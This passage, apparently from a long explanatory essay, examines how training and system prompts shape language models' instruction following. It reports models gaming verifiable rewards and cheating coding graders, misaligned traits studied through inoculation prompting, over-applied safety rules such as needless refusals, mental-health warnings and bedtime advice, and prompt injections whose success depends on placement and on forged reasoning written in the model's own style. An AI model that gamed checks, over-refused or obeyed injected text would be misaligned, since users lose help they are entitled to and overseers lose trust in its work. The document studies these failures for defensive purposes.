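A better test would both lower and raise the model's attention to the line about the spring sale. At message 2 of a chat on the cooking site, an experimenter could lower that attention to its usual level at message 40. In other chats, they could raise it at message 40 to its usual level at message 2. If falling attention causes the fading, the first change should make the model stop mentioning the sale early, and the second should make it mention the sale again. If the model still mentions the sale at message 2 after the first change, the cause is probably the messages that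 have accumulated by message 40, such as the model's own replies that left the sale out.

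## How does training teach a model to obey too broadly?

A transformer can learn to weigh instructions in many ways, and its training determines which it uses. After training a model on ordinary text, developers usually train it further in two ways. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

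Both methods reward visible compliance. If a request asks for three bullet points, the example answer has three, and a scorer can count them. In most training conversations, the model should satisfy the latest request, and every instruction applies. Few examples reward a model for leaving an instruction unused when it doesn't apply, though outsiders can't count these examples because, as Zhang and colleagues note, developers rarely disclose how they train models on system messages.

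In a hypothetical example, one model follows every instruction in its prompt. Another judges whether each instruction applies, and it follows 97% of those that do and ignores 90% of those that don't. If 2% of the training conversations contain an instruction that doesn't apply, the first model is right 98% of the time and the second 96.9%, so training favours following every instruction. The second model does better only when such conversations make up more than about 3% of the total.

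Some evidence fits this account, though it comes from a test of information, not instructions. In *MisleadQA* (2026), models judged whether a piece of context applied to a question. They were right in 96 to 100% of cases when the context applied, but in only 62% when it didn't, even though its scope was written in the text.

Gaps in training data can also make a model less likely to follow instructions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that fine-tuning data rarely contains, such as requests for deliberate typing errors or code without comments. It attributes failures to "cognitive inertia", in which habits from training persist despite the current instruction.

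### When a constraint beats the question

A program can check an answer's word count much more easily than its quality. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of rewarding a model only for what a program can check. They added constraints such as a minimum length or a required keyword to ordinary requests, and used reinforcement learning to reward an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 for meeting the constraints.

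| Test | Before | Rewarded for constraints | Rewarded for constraints and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints also used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answer quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Trained with constraints alone, the model got much better at following them but much worse at answering. Its scores on school maths and general knowledge fell by only about 1 and 2 points, so the training had not broadly damaged its abilities. In one case, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and also required at least 972 words and several unrelated keywords. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold instead of working out the price.

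For the last column, a second model rated each answer that met at least some constraints. Good answers earned an extra point and poor ones lost half a point. This restored most of the lost quality but removed most of the improvement on new constraints.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same trade-off in five setups with small models. On average, training on constraints raised the share of replies that met them from 27% to 45%, while quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The judge rated each reply against the request without its constraints, so a reply could lose marks for obeying an awkward constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training, so awkward constraints can't explain the whole drop.

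The problem also appears in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large recent model. Its explanation scored 9.33 when the model received one request alone. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its entire reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which scored 2.00 for quality and full marks for compliance.

The researchers' remedy, CALIF, starts from Bayes' rule. The best reply y to a request x with constraints c is the one that maximises

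log P(c | y, x) + log P(y | x)

The first term measures whether the reply meets the constraints. The second measures how likely the reply would be if the user had made the same request without the constraints. Automatic checks omit the second term, so CALIF adds a small bonus when the reply's average log-probability per token falls between two reference values. These values come from the original model's replies to the request with and without the constraints.

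Replies above that range get no reward. Rewarding high probability without an upper limit taught one model to repeat itself. Its replies grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, and their quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9. With CALIF, the five setups met the constraints in 35% of replies and kept their quality at 4.6.

In both studies, the constraints came after the request. A model trained this way could learn to favour whatever comes last in a message, as well as constraints in general. Putting the constraints first in half of the examples would help separate the two effects.

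### OpenAI's goblins

A reward can also encourage behaviour that no instruction requested. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which the company didn't find especially alarming.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and much of it came from users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The published parts of the Nerdy system prompt describe a playful, wise mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language", but they don't mention any creatures.

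OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

The company had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions grew with that prompt during training, they grew by nearly the same proportion without it. Because they started from a lower rate without the prompt, they could still be far rarer there, which explains how the habit could spread while most mentions of goblins still came from users of the Nerdy prompt.

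OpenAI describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these happen to mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins in more of its training answers. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforces the habit because the model learns to imitate them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

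OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and goblin mentions rose again with that model even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI therefore added an instruction telling Codex not to mention these and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

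This differs from system-prompt bleed because the model mentioned goblins even in chats without the Nerdy prompt. Training had turned a side effect of one instruction into a general habit.

### Inoculation prompting

Adding an instruction during training can also have the opposite effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and capital letters, and the model learned both habits. But when every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the prompt was removed, often still in capitals.

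Tan and colleagues suggest that less surprising training examples change a model less. When the prompt asks for Spanish, a Spanish answer is unsurprising, so training on it puts little pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

To keep an unwanted trait from spreading beyond the training task, the training prompt has to describe that trait. Models trained to write insecure code can become malicious on other subjects too. The training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost entirely prevented this, but a prompt that described the model as a code writer without mentioning the flaws in its code did not.

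In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on code that passed a visible test but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such code, the model cheated less under ordinary prompts and wrote more correct solutions.

In four of five comparisons, prompts that produced more of the bad behaviour before training were better at preventing it afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. Small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much better at stopping a model from agreeing with wrong answers than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

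Inoculation makes a trait rarer in ordinary use but doesn't remove it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that never identified as Hitler without a system prompt but did 90% of the time with the inoculation prompt. That prompt asked only for answers that "a well-known 20th-century person" might have given.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), typing the English label for a trait brought back misaligned answers in 12 to 32% of cases. Using an invented word in training reduced this to at most 8%. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt is more likely to revive a trait when it puts the model in an internal state similar to its state under the training prompt. The prompt's wording is a poor predictor.

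Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come from using any fixed prompt during training. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* tested irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus, and in most setups some of them also weakened a trait when the prompt was absent. Replacing a fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases usually restored the wanted traits, but often also restored the unwanted ones.

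### Why one habit stayed with its prompt and another spread

The Nerdy prompt was present whenever its reward applied, so it might have confined mentions of goblins to conversations with that prompt, as an inoculation prompt does with Spanish. It may have failed because it asked for playfulness rather than goblins. Mentions of goblins would still have been fairly surprising under that prompt, and if surprise drives the change, training would have been more likely to alter the model's general habits.

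Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose a different explanation. They argue that a habit spreads when the training prompt leaves the model close to its default persona, because training then changes something that all its personas share. They tested this on 120 fine-tuned versions of two small models, covering four habits and 15 training prompts. One habit was mentioning goblins. They measured how closely each habit stayed with its prompt:

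narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. Habits were generally narrower when the prompt moved the model further, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Narrow habits depended more on the model's activity at the training prompt's tokens, while broad habits depended more on its activity at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which appear in every chat.

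To test for cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to web text under a playful-mentor prompt as it would by default. When they taught it to cheat on coding tasks, the cheating spread fully, and narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about 0. For goblin mentions, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so closeness to the default persona can't fully explain the goblin habit.

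Earlier goblin training made a much bigger difference:

| Goblin training | Mentions with the persona prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only under a persona prompt hardly changed the rate with other prompts. When it followed training under the default prompt, it raised that rate by a further 22 points.

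Reusing training answers is therefore a plausible cause of the spread at OpenAI. If developers put Nerdy answers into general fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt, they would teach the default persona to mention goblins. Inoculation avoids this by keeping the prompt on the examples that show the unwanted trait. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompt on the answers it reused.

The training method may matter too. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward through reinforcement learning, whereas the experiments in the table used supervised fine-tuning. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 4B on programming problems with a grader it could fool. The training prompt described the model as an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated in 50% of its answers under that prompt and in 54% under a prompt with an instruction not to cheat.

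An inoculation prompt that described and allowed the trick was only partly effective. The model still cheated in 23 to 45% of its answers, depending on the test prompt, and lost most of its accuracy gains. Results also varied widely between training runs.

To tell these explanations apart, a developer could repeat the Nerdy training with one prompt that asks for goblins and another that doesn't. For each prompt, the developer could reuse the answers both with and without it.

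### Training a model to leave an instruction unused

A developer can also limit a habit's spread directly. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers under its default prompt. When they trained Qwen3 4B to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. In the programming test, the penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% and largely preserved the gains in accuracy.

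This ties a habit to its prompt, but it doesn't teach the model to judge whether an instruction applies. *RLVF* (2024) describes a method that trains a model to use feedback where it is relevant and ignore it elsewhere. In tests on 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some situations, the method substantially reduced over-application, with only a small loss of compliance where the feedback did apply. But the model learned those particular pieces of feedback in training, so it might not be any better at judging whether a new instruction in its context window applies.

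*ScopeIF* (2026) comes closer to teaching that general skill. It uses reinforcement learning on a large set of instructions whose constraints each specify a scope, and its rewards depend on how badly a reply violates those constraints. The method consistently beat existing ones, especially on complex constraints with a scope. But it covers constraints that software can check, and an instruction to mention a sale "when relevant" requires more judgement.

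A small number of counterexamples may help. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), 5% of the training examples didn't show the unwanted trait. When these examples were given a variety of ordinary prompts instead of the inoculation prompt, the trained model showed the trait less, on average, under prompts that didn't ask for it.

For the cooking site, a developer could put the line about the spring sale in the system prompt of every training conversation, then mix questions about pans with requests for condolence letters. The developer would reward answers about pans that mention the sale and letters that don't.

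## Do safety instructions hold, and do they overreach?

Training a model takes time, but a developer can add a safety rule to its system prompt the same day. The model may stop following the rule later in a conversation, or it may apply the rule too broadly. Suppose the cooking site adds "Never suggest dishes with raw egg" because some of its visitors are pregnant. The assistant would break the rule if it offered a mousse made with raw egg whites at message 40. It would over-apply the rule if it refused to explain why raw egg can be risky, or turned down a request for mayonnaise made with pasteurised eggs.

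### Too many rules at once

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 20 guardrails, their term for rules that a reply clearly passes or fails, to the system prompt of a real choose-your-own-adventure game. Each guardrail told the model to output certain text under a certain condition, and the researchers then sent messages that met the conditions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 handled a few guardrails reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number grew. The test had no conflicting instructions, attacks, tools or long conversations, which would have made it harder. Real system prompts in the researchers' collection had 5.1 guardrails on average.

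Arithmetic may explain part of such a decline. If a model must follow every rule to pass a test, one that follows each rule 80% of the time will pass 80% of tests with one rule, 33% with five and about 1% with 20. Mu and colleagues suspect that too many guardrails also overwhelm a model's "working memory".

They also tried to distract models from the system prompt by filling the context with 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. Examples spread over several turns were generally more distracting than examples in one message. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained, adding more examples increased the distraction only when they were spread over turns. Examples presented this way look like the model's own earlier replies, so the effect resembles the priming described earlier.

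Training helped considerably. From 1,850 real system prompts, Mu and colleagues generated about 18,500 user messages. Roughly half were designed to make a model break its guardrails. The rest were compatible with the guardrails, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on good answers, then on pairs of better and worse ones. The trained model followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every benchmark, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini on the instruction hierarchy. Split-softmax, which Li and colleagues developed to counter persona drift, helped little.

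These models are now old. The leading models usually followed the system's rule in the 2026 tests by McCauley and colleagues, but those tests didn't vary the number of rules. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows a prompt with dozens of rules, far more than Mu and colleagues tried, and the results below suggest that prompts like it still have a strong effect. But many of its rules reinforce what Claude mostly does anyway. The rules in the adventure game required arbitrary text that the model had no other reason to produce, which makes them a harder test of the prompt itself.

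### Harm prevented and help refused

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both sides of the trade-off. It compares four models with and without the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat service, on harmful requests and on requests that touched on sensitive subjects but deserved an answer. Both sets covered 16 policy areas in seven languages.

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely, without prompt | With prompt | Harmless requests refused, without prompt | With prompt |
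|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The prompt made all four models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. On Fable 5.1, it prevented about 49 unsafe answers per 1,000 harmful requests and added about 3 refusals per 1,000 harmless ones.

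Whether that is a good trade depends on how many sensitive requests are really harmful. Let g be the fall in unsafe answers, c the rise in needless refusals, and w the number of needless refusals that would be as bad as one unsafe answer. The prompt does more good than harm when the harmful share of these requests is above

c / (wg + c)

If both errors count equally (w = 1), the threshold is 7% for Fable 5.1 and 27% for Sonnet 5. If an unsafe answer counts ten times as much, the thresholds fall to 0.7% and 3.6%. So the same kind of prompt is more clearly worthwhile on Fable 5.1 than on Sonnet 5, at least for a service whose users rarely ask for anything dangerous.

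The benefit is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Anthropic grades conservatively, and many answers it marked unsafe actively discouraged drug use but included some procedural detail. In one, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to inject more safely. If some of these answers would have protected a drug user from injury, suppressing them is partly overreach. The comparison also covers the whole claude.ai prompt, so it can't show which rules produced the change.

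The test also understates overreach, because it counts only refusals. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells the model to end factual answers about suicide by noting that the topic is sensitive and offering to help find support. A suicide prevention researcher could get this note after every answer, and none of those answers would count as a refusal.

Fading remained a problem in longer conversations. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with fewer safeguards) sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to voice an extremist persona when a user framed the request as an academic or historical exercise. The claude.ai prompt partly corrected these lapses.

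### Claude's long-conversation reminder

Anthropic had tried to deal with long conversations in 2025 by adding a reminder partway through. That August, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour, told The New York Times that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), which excerpts the article, reports that Anthropic had introduced a new system intended to get Claude to treat users' theories critically and express concern about mood shifts or grandiose thoughts.

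The description closely matches a text called the long-conversation reminder, which Anthropic's software adds to the end of a user's message. Copies that users published contain several paragraphs of rules. Under these rules, Claude should not open with praise, and should use emojis only if the user does or asks for them. It should evaluate theories critically, point out their flaws, and give honest feedback even when it is unwelcome. If Claude notices signs of mania, psychosis or detachment from reality, it should share its concerns openly and may suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person. It should break character if role play seems to be confusing the user.

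The copies are very probably accurate, because nearly the same paragraphs appear in the system prompt Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.1. That model therefore received largely the same instructions twice, in the system prompt at the start of the context and in the reminder near the end.

Some users hated the reminder. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem* describes people whose AI collaborator began treating them as "potentially unstable", and calls the psychological effect immediate and devastating. Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders* says the system prompt's standing instruction to watch for mental health problems is reasonable in principle but devastating when a model applies it without context. These are critics' accounts, and they can't show how often the reminder changed an ordinary conversation or whether it helped anyone in trouble.

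Some of what they describe may be obedience rather than over-application. An instruction to evaluate "any theories, claims, and ideas" critically has no exception for a user who is thinking aloud, so a model that starts finding faults is following it. The paragraph on psychosis is different because it applies only "if Claude notices signs". A model that voices concern about an eccentric but healthy user has gone beyond that condition, though the instruction to stay vigilant even when the conversation begins harmlessly makes this more likely.

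The condition is also rare. According to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. Suppose a model with the reminder voices concern to 90% of people who have such symptoms and 1% of everyone else. At OpenAI's rate, only about 6% of the people it voices concern to would have the symptoms. If the symptoms were ten times as common in very long conversations, the figure would be 39%. The true rate could be higher than OpenAI's, since people can be ill without showing it in a chat, but most long conversations will still be with people who don't need the warning.

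Anthropic kept the reminder, but the instructions around it changed:

- In October 2025, the system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 explained that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". They told the models to follow the reminder if it was relevant and otherwise to continue normally.
- By January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), the prompt for that model also stated that reasonable disagreement with Claude should not count as detachment from reality.
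- In September 2026, the prompt for Fable 5.1 told Claude to avoid claims about any person's mental state, because it depends on what the user tells it and can't verify that. It should also avoid "auditing the conversation" when it raises a concern.
- In November 2026, the prompt for Opus 5 still described the reminder. It also told Claude to treat users as capable adults unless it suspects that it is talking with a minor.

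These edits address much of what users complained about, but the prompts don't give a reason for them, so the complaints may not have been the cause. The Fable 5.1 prompt still gives Claude the delicate job of noticing signs of psychosis and sharing its concerns without making claims about the person's state of mind.

Anthropic could test whether the reminder overreaches by replaying the same long conversations with and without it, then counting how often the model expresses needless concern about healthy users and how often it misses warning signs in users who are in trouble. A third set of runs with the reminder in the system prompt would show how much its late position matters.

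### Why did Claude tell people to go to bed?

In 2026 Claude became known for telling users to go to sleep, a different kind of fussing. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes hundreds of reports on Reddit, some months old. One user was told this three times in one night. Another often got the advice at around 8:30 in the morning, with a promise to continue the next day. Some people found this thoughtful and others annoying.

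Anthropic didn't immediately answer Fortune's questions. But Sam McAllister, a member of its staff, wrote on X that the behaviour was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models.

Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI lab, suggested to Fortune that a system prompt might be responsible. A plausible candidate is an instruction in the January 2026 prompt for Opus 4.5, which asks Claude to maintain a consistent approach of "care for the person's mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation". A model that applied this too widely might well tell people to go to bed. The reports concern Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Their prompts probably included the same words, since the later prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 also do.

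Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, thought that Claude was repeating phrases that occur in similar situations in its training data. People who have talked for hours often end by saying good night. This explanation also fits the mistakes about the time, because a model can continue a familiar pattern without any information about the actual time.

McAllister's reply suggests that training is the main cause, because Anthropic can edit a system prompt at any time and wouldn't need a new model to fix a problem that came mainly from the prompt. The behaviour may also occur where the claude.ai prompt isn't used. *Claude's "Go to Sleep" Bug Explained*, a post on a site for developers, offers a remedy for people who use Claude through its programming interface (API), and Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that updates to the claude.ai prompt don't apply there. However, the post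 is weak evidence, and a developer's own prompt could contain similar instructions.

The remedy proposed in the post is a single line, "Do not comment on the user's sleep, energy, or wellbeing". Even if it works as reliably as promised, that would be little evidence about the cause, since an instruction can suppress a trained habit. The line could itself overreach by stopping a model from commenting on sleep when a user needs it to, for example when they mention that they have been awake for 30 hours and are about to drive home.

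Derikiants offered another possibility, that Claude wraps up when its context is nearly full. Claude Fable 5 similarly tends to suggest a new session when shown a countdown of remaining tokens, but a nearly full context wouldn't explain bedtime advice in short sessions.

Training seems more likely to be the main cause, though the prompt may contribute. Anthropic could test this by running the same long conversations with no system prompt, with the full claude.ai prompt, and with that prompt minus the words about physical wellbeing. If Claude recommends sleep equally often in all three, the habit comes from training. If it does so only with those words, the prompt is triggering it, although training would still have shaped how the model responds to them.

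### Stated once, repeated, explained or trained

A rule that a developer states once can work well and quickly. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* reports that the model's responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. Updates to the claude.ai prompt largely corrected this while the company worked on a fix in training. Developers also fix trivial habits this way. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) describes the rule against saying "honestly" as a "hot fix" for a word that was either hard to train out or reported too late. Such a fix works only in conversations that include it, so developers who use the API without a system prompt don't get it.

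The evidence for repeating a safety rule is indirect. Reminders slowed the fading of a persona in experiments by Leins and colleagues, and Anthropic was still using its own reminder 15 months after Askell described the new system, which suggests that the company finds it worthwhile. The evidence against repetition comes from the users' complaints and OpenAI's warning that repeated approval rules can make GPT-5.6 ask for permission needlessly. Repetition can restore a rule that has faded, but it mostly adds to the risk of overreach when the model is still following the rule.

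As with Anthropic's rule about ellipses, giving the reason for a safety rule should help the model judge where the rule applies. On the cooking site, "Raw egg can carry salmonella, which is dangerous in pregnancy" would let the assistant accept pasteurised eggs and talk freely about food safety. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 prompt includes reasons for some of its rules. For example, it tells Claude not to use formatting in emotional chats because formatting makes them feel more formal. But the prompt doesn't show whether giving a reason works better than stating the rule alone.

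Giving a reason for a rule also lets people argue that the reason doesn't apply. A visitor can say that the eggs in a mayonnaise recipe are pasteurised, and the assistant can't check. This hardly matters for mayonnaise, but it does for dangerous requests, especially with a model that accepts legitimate-sounding framings as readily as Mythos 5.1 did. The child-safety rules in the Fable 5.1 prompt use "NEVER" and "MUST NOT", and they address such arguments directly by telling Claude to refuse if it finds itself reframing a request to make it appropriate.

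Training can make a model behave safely without a rule in the context. Anthropic tested its Claude 4.5 models without a system prompt to see their underlying tendencies. In simulated multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. On single messages, these models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests, so the improvement did not come from refusing more. The newer models differ from Opus 4.1 in many other ways, so training on suicide and self-harm may account for only part of the gain.

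Anthropic also had the models continue real conversations about mental health struggles that earlier Claude models had begun, sometimes badly. This is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with earlier replies presented as its own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1.

Training can also make a model over-apply a value. In a similar test on conversations where Claude may have been telling users what they wanted to hear, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's result to training that emphasised pushback, which it found could "feel excessive to the user". It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this probably explains the lower score. Safety prompts involve a similar trade-off, but an operator can delete an excessive rule from a prompt in a minute,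 while a trained habit remains until the developer retrains the model.

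## What does the weight of late text mean for prompt injection?

Suppose a visitor asks the cooking site's assistant to find a pancake recipe online and summarise it. The assistant opens a web page with an instruction at the bottom for AI models to end their answers with the word "pineapple". If the summary ends with "pineapple", the prompt injection has worked. This is harmless, but an agent that can send email or spend money could follow a harmful instruction, and its user might never see that instruction.

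A retrieved page is often the last thing a model reads before it answers, so a model that favours recent text would be more likely to follow an injection in that page. This preference varies between models. In the WhoWins tests by Laddha and colleagues, when later lines conflicted with an operator's policy sent first, Qwen usually followed the later lines and gpt-oss usually followed the policy.

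### Moving the same injection around

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of position by moving an injection while keeping its wording fixed. Their agents carried out 30 long tasks that involved reading many files, messages and web pages. The researchers put the injection at the start, middle or end of one of these sources, and counted only the runs in which the agent read it. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

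| Tasks | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office work | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

The end was the most effective position in all three kinds of task. But the gain over the start was 11.7 points on GPT-4o, an old model, and only 0.4 and 3.4 points on GPT-5.4. The two models did different tasks, which may account for part of the difference.

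Changing the order in which an agent read its sources made little difference in 1,440 further tests. This is weaker evidence against a recency effect than it seems, because an agent can act after each tool result, so every injection is the newest text at some point, whatever the order.

The type of source mattered more than position. GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a README or to-do file as when it was in a code or data file. README files normally contain instructions for using a project, so a model has some reason to treat them as guidance. The sources that had the most influence differed between models. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to calendar entries and documents on a shared drive.

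Other experiments on position disagree with one another. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026) reports that attacks on older models succeeded 62.1% of the time when the attack text came just before the code to be written, and 22.7% when it was far away. But a comment directly above a function usually describes that function, so the models may have been responding to relevance as well as recency. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), moving a malicious comment around a code file made no significant difference for either of the two models tested.

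*ToolHazard* (2026) found that injections worked better in the later fields of a single tool response, but also when the agent met them at an earlier step of its task. An early injection may have more chances to be read. When Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, moved an injection from the first tool result to the third, its success on GPT-4o mini fell from 60% to 10%, mostly because the agent finished before reaching it. Among the runs that did reach it, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first result and 2 of 7 at the third, but these are too few runs to tell whether position still matters once the agent reaches the injection.

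The position of an injection can have opposite effects on similar models. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested agents that read screenshots and found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections, while Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable to early ones.

Attacks also appeared to work better late in the prompt in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), where they succeeded 73.2% of the time at the end of the prompt and 57.0% of the time inside a document. But moving the text out of the document also changed its apparent source, so a model could have treated it as the user's own words.

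Recency therefore probably helps some injections on some models, but it can't be the main reason that they work.

### When a web page sounds like the user

A better-supported explanation is that models infer who wrote a text partly from its style. To test this, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to identify a text's role from a model's hidden states. They put each passage of ordinary web text inside the tags for each of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's private reasoning. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probes could learn only what the tags changed.

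The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. The average was again 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text, so the style of the text had outweighed the tag.

The same thing happened when the researchers tagged users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool results. On four open models, the probes still gave these messages a 76 to 88% probability of coming from the user. This is the situation in a typical injection, where a web page contains a sentence that reads like a user's request.

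Ye and colleagues also tested whether the confusion affects behaviour. They wrote false reasoning in a model's own style and placed it in a user message along with a harmful request. Six OpenAI models that had complied with at most 4% of such requests complied with about 60% on average. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones, which suggests the models weren't judging the argument. When another model rewrote the false reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

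To test ordinary injections, the researchers put the same command on web pages and varied the text around it in 212 ways. They ranked 1,000 attempts by how strongly the probe classified the command as user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. Every command arrived in a tool result after the user's request, so that order can't explain the difference.

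McCauley and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in IH-Benchmark. Models resisted 75.4% of injected instructions that were simply appended to the legitimate content of a tool result. Resistance fell to 69.6% when formatting made the instruction look as if it came from outside that content, and to 64.0% when the injection also explicitly asked the model to switch tasks. Grok 4.20 instead resisted the most elaborate version much more often than the plain one (77.2% against 50.6%), perhaps because the plain version looked less like an attack.

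Ye and colleagues conclude that models that resist injections do so by memorising known attacks, not by recognising where text came from. Their evidence doesn't fully establish this, because the probes covered only four open models and rewriting the false reasoning may have changed more than its style.

But some results from closed models support them. In a test by Guo, Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 resisted three standard attacks every time but followed 33.3% of the injections written by a small model they had trained to attack GPT-4o. The standard attacks failed even when they were put in the same places, so the new wording made the difference.

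Position also affects role confusion. Ye and colleagues found that the later text came, the less it looked like a system message to the model, even with system tags. A late reminder from an operator could therefore gain influence from being recent but lose some by looking less official. In WhoWins, operators' messages did better when they came late, so the gain was larger than the loss.

### Training models to rank their sources

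Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced training on the instruction hierarchy in 2024. They taught models to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflicted. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the current version of this rule as a set of acceptable replies that shrinks with each role, in the order system, developer, user, tool:

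B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i, if at least one reply belongs to both sets

B_i = B_(i−1), otherwise

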